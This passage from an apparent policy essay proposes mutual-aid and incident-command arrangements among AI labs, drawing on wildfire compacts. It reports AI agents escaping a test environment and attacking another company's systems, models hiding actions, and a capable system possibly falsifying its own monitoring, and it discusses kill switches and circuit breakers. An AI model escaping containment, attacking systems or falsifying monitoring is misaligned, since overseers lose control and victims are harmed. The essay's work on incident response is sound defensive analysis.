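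It is less clear that more engines would have saved it. Pasadena's fire chief, Chad Augustin, said that crews could have used a hundred engines early in the evening. Tim Chavez, a retired fire behaviour analyst, doubted that a hundred more would have made any difference, because the wind was carrying embers far past the crews and each new crew went straight to rescuing people. Both may be right, because engines that could not stop the fire could still have helped people leave. A count of unfilled requests measures how strained responders were, but it should not be used to estimate how much damage more help would have prevented.

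### What would replace the governor's declaration

The declaration gives other states reason to believe the need is real, because an elected official has vouched for it and the requesting state will have to pay for what it receives. It also brings the compact's legal protections into force. A governor can issue one quickly, at least when the emergency is obvious. Cal OES's *A Year After the LA Fires* says Governor Gavin Newsom proclaimed an emergency on the day the Los Angeles fires started, while visiting Pacific Palisades.

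A governor could do the same for an AI incident. NGA lists cyber work among the help states can lend through EMAC. It also cites an Arizona law that lets the governor deploy private-company employees who volunteer, presumably including a lab's engineers. But a governor declares an emergency in a particular state, and an intrusion by AI agents may have no obvious location. The governor would also have to hear about the intrusion, possibly from a company with no legal duty to report it.

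The simplest alternative is to let the organisation in trouble declare its own emergency. It usually knows first, and it has little reason to raise a false alarm, since asking for help costs money and reveals a failure. It is more likely to ask too late. Victims such as Hugging Face should also have the right to ask, because otherwise the lab whose agents caused the trouble could decide whether help came. But legal protection for the helpers would still require a public act, either an official's decision at the time or a law that lists the triggering events in advance.

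### A test of triggers on ten incidents

The most careful attempt at such a list is in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). It gives eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order, for deciding when an AI incident should bring governments together across borders. Deciding when one lab should send engineers to another is a different question, but both decisions need a test that somebody can apply quickly, with poor information.

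| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
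| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The assessor ends with one of three verdicts. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. If the answer to the third criterion is yes, the assessor escalates the incident whether or not anyone has been harmed. Otherwise, an incident normally has to be both severe and spreading across borders to be escalated.

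Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, considering what evidence would have been available at each point. They classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". A Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for espionage against several countries qualified for escalation at once. The exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, led to an alert. Researchers had got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, but little harm had followed. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

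Two of the escalations are less well supported than they appear. One concerned sexualised fake images that thousands of people made with the chatbot Grok, and the other concerned psychological harm among chatbot users. No single image or conversation was severe enough on its own, so the assessors grouped them under the fourth criterion and judged the combined harm. But they report that neither group reached level 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. The escalations therefore relied on the assessors' judgment that the overall harm was worse than the scale indicated.

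Mutual aid comes too late if it is triggered only by confirmed harm. A lab may see that someone has copied its model, but it can't see what the thief does with it on other people's computers. The people who can see the harm don't know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues would trigger a response before harm is confirmed when three conditions are met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the effect. Public health already works this way. For example, World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

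In the companion article, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado object that part of the EU's definition of a serious incident is impractical. It depends on whether someone has infringed duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Engineers can't decide that while responding to an incident, so Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand.

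The test covered only ten incidents, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. It also cannot show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, because it used only incidents that somebody had already thought worth recording. That is a serious gap for a compact that would send people to respond. If every AI agent that escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 counted as a loss of control, the third criterion might have been met hundreds of times.

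The Hugging Face break-in looks like a clear loss of control by a developer, so the third criterion should have applied from the first day. But neither company knew until 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's, so a trigger written from the developer's side would have been met for more than a week without either company noticing.

Fire services avoid much of this trouble by separating readiness from dispatch. They move engines closer when dangerous wind is forecast, and few people mind if no fire follows. An AI compact could likewise put named people on standby and start the sharing of evidence when a theft or escape is suspected, then send those people when the affected party requests help.

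### When one flaw hits every lab

Fire engines run short when several fires burn at once, which happens because the same wind blows on all of them. AI labs could also need help at the same time if they depend on the same software, chips or cloud providers.

Suppose six labs join a compact, and each has a 5% chance of a serious incident in any given week. One of them is hit. It can expect little help if at least three of the other five are hit in the same week. If incidents at different labs are independent, the chance of this is

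10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five of the others are hit. A lab in trouble would find most of its neighbours in trouble about once in 860 incidents, and the compact would look like an excellent bargain.

Now suppose that each lab's risk is still 5% a week, but that half of each lab's incidents come from a flaw shared by all six. The flaw causes incidents at every lab at once in 2.5% of weeks. When one lab has an incident, there is a 50% chance (0.025 ÷ 0.05) that the shared flaw caused it and all the others have been hit too. Coincidences between separate incidents add almost nothing to this figure. The chance that help fails has therefore risen from 0.12% to about 50%, although no lab is more likely to have an incident than before.

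Some of this would be hard to see in the compact's record. Separate incidents mostly fall in different weeks, but a shared flaw causes six in the same week, so the flaw would account for only about 15% of the weeks in which anything went wrong. Someone who counted weeks would conclude that the compact usually worked, even though it failed half the labs in trouble.

A real flaw would probably not hit every lab in the same week. If each of the other labs had a one in two chance of being hit, the 50% would fall to roughly 25%, still around 200 times the figure for independent incidents. But a lab might stop helping even if it wasn't hit. Once news of a shared flaw got out, every lab would want its best people checking its own systems, and a right to refuse like EMAC's would let it keep them.

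Members would therefore need to find out early whether an incident shares a cause with others. Gomez and colleagues designed their fourth criterion for this purpose, borrowing the idea from EU rules that make financial firms count related computer failures together. But to notice a match, somebody has to see incidents at several labs, and each lab currently sees mainly its own.

When several labs share a flaw, a repair that one of them finds works for all of them, whereas a fire engine can only be at one fire at a time. The first lab to understand the problem can help the others by telling them what it found, without sending anyone. In such an incident, the duty to share findings is probably worth more than the duty to lend staff.

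### Relying on the neighbours

Members of a compact also have an incentive to prepare less. A fire service that can count on its neighbours may buy one fewer engine, and if every member does the same, the shared pool shrinks until it can't cover even a single day of heavy demand.

AI labs may feel this temptation more strongly than towns do, because a lab largely chooses how well it secures its systems and how boldly it tests its models, while a town can't choose its weather. A careless lab would call for help more often and have less to lend in return. It would save money on precautions, and engineers from the careful labs would spend their time dealing with the results.

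The compacts require members to do some minimum of preparation. EMAC obliges them to plan, keep an inventory and fill gaps in their procedures, though only "to the extent practical". The firmest numbers in NEMA's manual are for officials and exercises, and it also calls for each state to have at least four people trained to run the request process. EMAC sets no minimum number of fire engines and no penalty for a state that lets its fire service deteriorate.

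An AI compact would need to be stricter. It could require each lab to keep a response team of a certain size, store the records an investigator would need, and name the people it could normally lend. An outside auditor could check the list, but a surprise drill would be more convincing, since a lab can easily list engineers who have never worked on an incident. The compact could also limit how much help a member may claim after failing a drill. Refusing help altogether would be a poor punishment, because the victims of an AI incident are often outside the lab that caused it.

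Requiring each lab to keep a minimum capacity discourages free-riding but does little when a shared flaw affects every lab at once. Suppose each of the six labs keeps ten responders and a serious incident needs 25. If one lab is hit, the other five can lend three each to cover the shortfall. If all six are hit, they need 150 responders but have only 60, so no lab has any to spare.

The remaining option is a reserve that none of them owns. California owns fire engines that it stations with local departments, and it moves crews towards danger before a fire starts. In December 2017, 24 engines were waiting in Ventura County when the Thomas fire broke out, and fire chiefs credit them with saving hundreds of buildings. That estimate may be too high, because the chiefs gave it while asking the legislature for $100 million for more of this work, but the reasoning is sound.

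Moving engines early depends on guessing where they will be needed. Los Angeles County had placed three strike teams in advance on 7 January 2025, but the nearest crews to Pacific Palisades were in Woodland Hills and Agoura Hills, according to FireRescue1.

A reserve for AI incidents might be a public team, or one that the labs pay for jointly, with its own computing power. It would also have to be technically independent, since a team that relied on the same software as the labs could be hit by the same flaw. To meet the full need in the worst week of the example above, it would require 90 people who understand frontier models and have no urgent work for the rest of the year. A team of 15 is more realistic. It could fill one lab's staff shortage or, in a shared emergency, work on the common repair while the labs' own staff contained the damage.

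Predicting where help will be needed may be easier with AI than with fire. In November 2026 Cal OES positioned engines and crews ahead of a series of storms at the request of four counties, according to the news feed on its *October 2017 Fires* page. A lab could make the same kind of request before a dangerous test. For example, OpenAI could have asked a reserve team to watch the network during its cyberattack tests in July 2026.

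## Who is in command when outside helpers arrive

Engineers who join another lab's response need to know whose orders to follow, and the lab needs to know what it may ask of them. EMAC settles this for states. In the version Kentucky enacted, borrowed forces stay "under the command and control of their regular leaders", but their units come under the "operational control" of the state that asked for help. The Maryland Code's *Interstate Emergency Management and Civil Defense Compact* (2013), a separate agreement written with bombs and sabotage in mind, uses almost the same wording.

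### What each side may order

Neither compact defines these terms, but in practice operational control is the right to assign tasks. California can send an Oregon strike team to protect the houses on a particular street, then move it an hour later. The team's leader decides who does what. Oregon remains responsible for pay and discipline, so a California chief who is unhappy with an Oregon firefighter can complain to the team leader or send the team home, but can't punish anyone.

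The EMAC clause puts whole units under California's control, which suggests that a chief shouldn't split up a crew and assign its members to leaders they don't know. Visiting forces get the same powers as local ones except the power of arrest, which California has to grant specifically. EMAC treats the helpers as California's agents if somebody sues over their work.

Oregon can't set its own strategy for the California fire or move its crew to another fire where it thinks they would be more useful. Oregon could have refused to send the crew, but EMAC has no separate rule on recalling a crew that is already at work. A crew leader can turn down a task as too dangerous. American wildland firefighters have a set procedure for this, which includes suggesting a safer way to do the job.

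### The California fires of 1970

The compact clause determines who gives the orders, but several hundred people from different agencies also need a common way of carrying them out. The 1970 fires showed that California lacked one. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* reports that the fires killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. O'Reilly's *The Incident Management System (IMS)* puts the death toll at 13 and the losses at more than $233 million.

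The agencies were willing to cooperate but had trouble doing it. According to the US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*, too many people reported to one supervisor, lines of authority were unclear, radios were incompatible, and agencies used different words for the same things. The worst problem was probably that nobody had clearly stated what the crews were trying to achieve.

In 1971 Congress paid for Forest Service researchers to design something better. The project became FIRESCOPE, short for Firefighting Resources of California Organized for Potential Emergencies, and the main state and local fire agencies of southern California joined the following year. FIRESCOPE produced the Incident Command System, for running a single incident, and a separate system for dividing scarce crews among several incidents.

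The agencies agreed on common terms in 1976, tried parts of the system on real fires in 1978, and were using it widely across southern California by 1981. The federal government later based its system for all emergencies on this work. FEMA's *An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* dates the first national document to 2004. AI labs could borrow the finished design, but neighbouring fire departments needed four years to agree on vocabulary, which suggests that labs should agree on theirs before an incident.

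### How the Incident Command System works

Every wildfire has one incident commander, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Incident Management and Response* (2023). The first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone with the right qualifications for that fire takes over. If the fire exceeds the commander's qualifications before then, the commander continues with whatever work the crews present can safely manage.

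The system divides the work into five functions. Command sets the objectives, operations carries them out, planning gathers information and writes the plan, logistics finds supplies, and finance tracks time and costs. On a fire with four firefighters, one person may handle all five. On the largest fires, which can involve more than 1,000 people, each function has its own staff.

Each person reports to one supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* recommends a span of control of about five people per supervisor. On large fires, the commander approves a written plan for each work period so that crews from other states can read their objectives.

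The commander's authority comes from a delegation, usually a letter from the official responsible for the land. NIFC's blank form gives the commander full authority over the people, equipment and spending on the fire, and makes the commander accountable to that official. In NIFC's *Sample Delegations of Authority Agency Administrator to IMT and Leader’s Intent* (2023), a Colorado land manager hands over a fire. The manager's first two considerations are keeping firefighters and the public safe and doing as little environmental damage as possible.

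A delegation can also limit costs, set rules for talking to the press, and cover threats to neighbouring land, according to other NIFC guidance. The Texas Interagency Coordination Center's *Delegation of Authority Development Process* adds standards for returning the fire to local management, so the land manager decides in advance what conditions must be met before the outside team leaves.

When a fire crosses a boundary, or several agencies have legal responsibility for it, the responsible agencies set up a unified command. Each agency names a commander. The commanders work at one post, agree on one set of objectives and issue one plan, and no agency gives up its legal authority. An agency that has only lent engines doesn't name a commander and deals with the command through a liaison officer.

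### Where it works poorly

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined how federal search and rescue teams used the system in nine disasters. They found that it worked best when the responders already formed a community, when the demands were routine for them, and when few new groups and improvised arrangements emerged. An AI incident would currently meet none of these conditions. Engineers from rival labs may know one another socially, but they have hardly ever responded to an incident together.

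Uninvited helpers cause trouble even when the command system is working. The 9/11 Commission (2004) credited that system with much of the success of the emergency response at the Pentagon in September 2001. Yet Arlington County, which led the response, concluded that people and units who came on their own had complicated command and increased the danger to everyone else. The 200 men on Maine's ten-acre fire in 1947 were an earlier example of this problem.

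Unrequested helpers could do more damage in an AI incident than at a fire because they can work remotely, where no roadblock can stop them. A well-meaning researcher who logs in to a compromised server looks much like the intruder and may overwrite traces investigators need. A commander could reduce the risk by giving access only to people with an assigned task and publishing an address where everyone else can send their findings.

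### Applying the clause to an AI lab

Suppose an agent escapes a lab's test environment and is running on machines the lab rents from a cloud provider. A rival lab sends six engineers, and CISA sends a team.

Like a borrowed fire crew, the rival's engineers would take tasks from the host lab through their own leader, who could refuse a task that was illegal or would expose their employer's secrets. The host would give them the access they need for their task. But, as with the rule on arrest, they couldn't shut down a service or copy a model's weights without specific authorisation.

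The cloud provider controls its own machines and has other customers on them, so the host can ask it to act but can order only what their contract allows. The provider should probably share a unified command with the lab. CISA can advise a private company but can't usually give it orders, and would join the command only if it had a legal power to use. The rival lab would have no seat, because seats go to organizations with legal responsibility, but the host should still listen to its engineers, who may understand the model best.

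Borrowed engineers would also have narrower authority than a fire crew has under EMAC, because a contract between labs covers only systems that a signatory controls.

### Who decides what

Often, someone other than a system's developer has the technical means to stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls this person or organisation the "intervention owner". It recommends identifying the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident, then finding out who owns that measure and how to reach them. A compact could settle much of this beforehand. The table compares the position in the United States with one possible allocation.

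| Decision | Who can take it today | Who should take it under a compact |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | The company running it | The incident commander, or a named duty engineer if the commander can't be reached |
| Cut off computing | The data centre operator or cloud provider; a court can compel it | The provider, at the commander's request or on its own judgment if its other customers are in danger |
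| Preserve evidence | Each company, for its own records | An independent custodian, starting in the first hour |
| Inform victims | Any company that knows, though it may have no duty to | The commander, within hours; the outside evaluator if the commander doesn't |
| Resume work | The company that stopped | The lab's leadership, after an outsider confirms that it has met conditions set in advance |

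No American official yet has a power designed to stop a dangerous model. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals for emergency powers pending on 23 November 2026. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a large AI company to restrict a model or shut it down after a serious incident. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

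California is considering a similar power. Governor Newsom's November 2026 recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

Officials can sometimes get a similar result from a law written for another purpose. Around June, Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. A compact would partly meet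 that objection if it specified who could order what, and for how long. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds that kill switch proposals still leave these points dangerously unclear.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper treats cutting grid power as the last of six steps, after monitoring, revoking credentials, stopping the model, closing the facility and cutting its network. Private companies would take the early steps, so agreements among them are more useful than debating who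 may ask the electricity utility to cut the power.

Switching a machine off may erase evidence in its memory. The House bill would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. At present, a company generally has to keep evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and the government can require a cloud provider to hold records for 90 days while it seeks a court order. Neither rule puts anyone independent in charge of the evidence in the first hours. The custodian in the table could copy a machine's memory and freeze it before anyone deletes anything, though stopping an attack in progress should come first.

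The duty to inform victims also has a gap. State breach laws generally require an organisation that holds people's personal data to tell them if it leaks. In July 2026 that duty would have fallen on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew where the attack came from, which is not the kind of information these laws generally cover. The House bill would only partly help, because it requires notice of a shutdown order to the model's operators and users, and a victim may be neither.

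### The first 72 hours

An early-stage proposal from 2026 gives a timetable for a lab that suspects one of its models has produced a new cyberattack and evaded monitoring. In the first six hours, the lab secures its records before anyone settles on an explanation and, if it can, pauses the affected use of the model. By the end of the first day, an independent evaluator with access to the evidence is checking the lab's account. The lab writes a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences and preserves any disagreement among the investigators.

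On the second day, experts assess how serious the event is, while officials decide whether to halt access, warn other labs or alert the people who maintain the vulnerable software. The third day is mainly for telling the public what has happened and when to expect an update.

The best part of the arrangement is that it separates diagnosing the problem from deciding what to do about it. An engineer can estimate how likely an attack is to spread, but has no special standing to decide whether a hospital should lose a service to stop it. Under a delegation of authority in firefighting, the land manager similarly sets the priorities and the commander works out how to meet them.

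However, the timetable is too slow for the July 2026 incident. The agents were in Hugging Face's production systems for about three days, so officials would have been deciding whom to warn after much of the damage was done. The timetable also starts only when the lab notices the incident. Because the proposal's periods mark changes of emphasis, a lab could move warnings to affected companies into the first hours without disrupting the rest of the plan. The plan would also need to include the cloud provider and the victim, who may control the systems that matter most.

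### When the host caused the incident

A land manager who asks for help with a fire has usually done nothing wrong, but a lab that asks for help may have caused the incident. The lab's commander will be deciding what evidence to preserve and whom to tell while its lawyers prepare for lawsuits. This conflict of interest can shape an inquiry even without bad faith, as OpenAI's handling of the July 2026 incident shows. CrowdStrike's experts worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, and OpenAI chose which dates its outside analysts examined.

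One answer is to bring in a commander from outside the lab, as fire services routinely do when a local official delegates command of a large fire to a team from elsewhere. A compact could require this in defined cases, such as when an intruder has compromised the lab's monitoring, or when the lab's agents are still attacking other organisations an hour after the lab learned of the attack. The commander should probably come from a public reserve or an auditor, because few labs would let a competitor run their response.

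One objection to an outside commander is that they would spend the most urgent hours learning how the lab's systems work. The Incident Command System partly solves this by appointing a deputy. The US Forest Service allows the deputy to come from an assisting agency, but requires them to have the same qualifications as the commander and be ready to take over at any time. A lab could begin with its own commander and an outside deputy. If one of the defined cases arose, the two would swap roles, and the person who knew the systems would stay on as deputy.

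Fire command also has a safety officer, who can stop an unsafe act without taking over the whole response. An outsider with only that power could stop the lab from deleting records or restarting a model. This would be easier for a lab to accept than an outside commander, and it would cover the decisions where the lab's interests are most likely to conflict with everyone else's.

Either arrangement depends on the lab honoring the agreement, since under current law it could take back command of its servers at any time. A compact could at least require the lab to tell the other members and the government immediately if it did so. Keeping an outside commander in charge against the lab's wishes would require legislation.

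### When the harm is on another company's systems

EMAC gives the requesting state operational control only within its own borders. A lab's commander likewise has no authority over the victim's computers, even if the lab's agents are running out of control on them. In July 2026, OpenAI could stop its agents and Hugging Face could repair its servers, but neither could do both.

Unified command fits this case well once both companies know they are dealing with the same incident. Each would appoint a commander for its own systems, and the two commanders would agree on what to do first. OpenAI might have kept one agent under observation to learn how it got in, while Hugging Face might reasonably have wanted every agent stopped at once. If they couldn't agree, the victim should be able to insist on a stop, because it bears the risk of waiting.

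The method breaks down when there are many victims, because hundreds of commanders can't agree on a plan. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent on leased machines that gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while feeding false records to the firm that deployed it.

FIRESCOPE's other invention, the multi-agency coordination group, is better suited to this. When several fires compete for crews, the group decides which fires have priority, without directing anyone on the ground. A similar group could decide which victims of an AI incident get help first and pass findings among them, while each victim stayed in charge of its own computers.

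Victims may care more about information than about who can order a shutdown. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the House bill. This is only one executive's view, and someone whose company hosts other people's models has reason to be wary of kill switches.

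The House bill might not have covered the July break-in anyway. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were being tested when they escaped. The government could argue that such testing takes place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. The bill's text dates from 13 July, a week before the two companies worked out what had happened. Any law that follows should settle whether the exclusion still applies when agents escape during a test.

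### When agents outrun the chain of command

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes the break-in as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. The attack didn't have to pause for a human attacker to sleep, whereas the people responding to such an attack need sleep and have to talk to one another.

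Suppose a response has 31 people: a commander, five team leaders, and five responders under each leader. If a message takes five minutes to move up or down one level, a responder who sees something alarming waits 20 minutes for the commander's order. Hugging Face's 17,000 recorded events, spread evenly over three days, come to about four a minute, so roughly 80 more would have happened before the order arrived.

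The first fire crew to arrive starts work at once, without waiting for the commander to approve everything. AI responders could have the same freedom if the compact authorised certain actions in advance. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes circuit breakers from escalation. Circuit breakers act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Escalation is deliberate, and each harsher step needs approval from someone more senior and stays in force until someone has verified that the danger is over.

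Gruetzemacher would mainly use circuit breakers when control is lost by accident, for instance because many AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, and escalation when an AI system is working against human control. This distinction makes sense in hindsight but is hard to apply in the first ten minutes, when responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing. The July agents were trying to do well on a test, but to Hugging Face they looked like any determined attacker.

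An easier approach would be to sort actions by how much harm they would do if mistaken. An engineer or an automatic system could pause a test, revoke a credential or disconnect one group of machines without asking, because the lab can undo any of these within an hour or so. Shutting down a model that hospitals use, or closing a whole data centre, would still need approval from the commander and perhaps an official. The compact should also protect anyone who takes one of the listed actions in good faith, or people will hesitate for fear of blame.

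False alarms would be common at first, and an attacker might set them off on purpose to disrupt a lab. Pausing a test because of a false alarm is tolerable, but interrupting a public service is not, which is another reason to keep the automatic list short. Missing a real incident is more dangerous. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could falsify its own monitoring, in which case a circuit breaker that relied on those records would never trip. The trigger should therefore use records the agent can't reach, such as the cloud provider's own record of network traffic. Gruetzemacher adds that if the breaker fails, the machines should disconnect by default.

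## How helpers prove they are qualified and can be trusted

A commander who has never met the arriving helpers must decide quickly what work to give them. American wildland fire services have separate ways to show what a person can do, what an engine can do and, for some professions, what work the law allows a person to do. AI labs have versions of some of these. But a lab also needs to know whether it can trust a helper with its secrets, which hardly matters at a fire.

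### One firefighter, from training to check-in

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) publishes minimum standards for each job on a wildland fire. Its member agencies have agreed to meet these standards whenever they send people to fires around the country.

An Oregon firefighter who wants to become an engine boss, the person who runs one engine and its crew, must meet the requirements in a flowchart from NWCG (2025). She must already hold the qualification one level below, take courses in supervising a crew, fire behaviour and the Incident Command System, and complete a safety refresher. She must also be fit enough for "arduous" work, which is usually tested by a three-mile walk in 45 minutes with a 45-pound pack.

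Her home agency also opens a task book, which lists what an engine boss must be able to do. She goes to fires as a trainee, and an evaluator rates each task she performs. She must do some tasks on a real wildfire, but can do others in a realistic simulation. For rare events such as a vehicle crash, the evaluator can interview her about what she would do. Once she has met the standard on every task, a qualified engine boss recommends her, and an official at her agency decides whether to certify her. NWCG calls that decision a subjective judgment.

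Each year the agency issues her an Incident Qualification Card, known as a red card, which lists the positions she may fill. To stay current as an engine boss, she must have done that job or a related one successfully within the past five years. The limit is three years for dispatchers, people who cut down trees and people who work with aircraft.

Engines are classified too, under resource typing, which sorts crews and equipment into defined categories. A Type 1 engine pumps at least 1,000 gallons a minute and has a crew of four. A Type 3 engine has a weaker pump, a tank of at least 500 gallons and a crew of three, and suits rougher ground. If California asks for five Type 3 engines, Oregon knows what to send. Under guidance from the fire chiefs' association, IAFC, local officials work out the kind, type and amount of help they need before they ask for it.

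When an Oregon firefighter checks in at a California fire, staff compare her card with the request and don't test her again. California relies on Oregon's certification, which is reasonable because Oregon uses the same card at its own fires, so certifying people carelessly would endanger Oregon's own crews first.

### Local crews and lower standards

The national standards are mandatory only for national mobilization. A local department may use lower standards on its own land, so a volunteer without a red card can fight fires there but can't join a crew that the national system sends to another state.

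This causes difficulty when local and federal crews meet at the same fire. *Qualification Standards During Initial Action* (Stires, 2004), a memo by NWCG's then chair, addresses the problem. Under the memo, every agency accepts the others' standards during the first response. Once it is clear whose land is burning, the standards of the agency with jurisdiction apply. A volunteer could therefore work on the fire on the first afternoon and have to leave the next day. To avoid this, Stires told federal agencies to agree on standards with their local partners before the fire season.

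NWCG's rules still allow local agreements of this kind. They also let an agency set extra requirements for its own staff, but forbid it from imposing them on people from cooperating agencies. AI labs should copy this rule. Otherwise, a lab reluctant to admit outsiders could keep adding background checks until the incident was over.

Fire agencies are stricter with private companies. NWCG requires contractors to meet the national standard but exempts local mutual aid. A contractor earns money by appearing qualified, whereas neighbouring departments usually know each other's crews.

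People can also get credit for related experience. NWCG counts city firefighters' existing training towards three wildland positions, including engine boss, and offers short courses to fill the gaps. Such comparisons can be wrong, though. California's state certification guide, CICCS (2024), corrected a table that treated a national course on setting controlled burns as equivalent to two Californian ones, even though the national course included no practice with live fire.

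### What Article V of EMAC does

The red card works because agencies have agreed to accept it. For some professions an agreement between agencies isn't enough, because the law requires a licence. A paramedic with an Oregon licence can't normally practise in California.

Article V, as approved by the U.S. Congress, removes this obstacle by treating a person with a licence, certificate or permit from one member state as licensed in the state that requested their skill. That state's governor can set limits and conditions. According to EMAC, anyone who crosses a state line to help without using the compact loses this recognition. EMAC's figures show 68,482 people deployed on 2,806 missions since 2012.

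Article V would do very little for AI responders. No state licenses people to investigate a misbehaving model, so other states have nothing to recognise, and no general law forbids doing this work without a licence if the owner of the systems agrees. A few states do require some paid computer forensics examiners to hold a private investigator's licence, and Article V might help them. The main obstacle is getting the lab's consent, and a certificate from another state is unlikely to persuade a lab that won't show its models' records to strangers.

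States could create a licence for AI responders, but it is too early to know what an exam should cover. A compact could copy Article V in a more limited way, with labs agreeing in advance to accept one another's certified responders for a named role during an active incident, within limits each host had already set.

### What already exists

Cybersecurity has many certificates. The GIAC Certified Incident Handler exam, for example, covers how intrusions work and how to respond, and holders must renew the certificate every four years. This is a reasonable minimum for someone who will trace an intruder through a network. But like the engine boss's courses, and unlike her task book, it doesn't require anyone to watch the candidate handle a real incident. It also doesn't test whether the candidate can explain a model's behaviour.

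A government security clearance shows that officials have checked someone's background and are willing to give them access to classified information. Getting one may take months, and normally only citizens are eligible. A clearance is not evidence of technical skill, and a cleared engineer may still work for the host's main competitor.

Under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, CISA leads technical help for victims, the FBI leads the investigation of the attacker, and intelligence officials provide support. A lab therefore knows which agency to call, but not whether the responders will know anything about AI models.

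The most useful starting point is a small group of evaluators who have already worked with several labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). OpenAI had therefore already worked with METR when it needed outside investigators in July.

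### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues were to answer seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced this behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

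The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. After the three investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including raw reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

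They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received a broader set of 1,196 records, some of which they had already seen. They then checked how complete the records were by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A compact should require a check like this whenever the host chooses the evidence, because it can reveal gaps without giving outsiders free access to the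 host's systems.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. However, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text.

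METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also acknowledge that, while negotiating the edits, they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, a compact that guaranteed access would put investigators under less pressure, because they wouldn't depend on the host's goodwill.

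Anthropic offered METR broader terms in September 2026, after Claude models had broken into outside systems in four separate incidents during cybersecurity tests. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information. Preparing for the investigation had already helped, because Anthropic found the fourth incident only after it began gathering records for METR.

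METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Six days was too short for that, but responders can't wait eight weeks for advice on stopping an attack. A compact could guarantee terms like OpenAI's within the first day or two, and terms closer to Anthropic's after the emergency.

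### When the helper is the weak point

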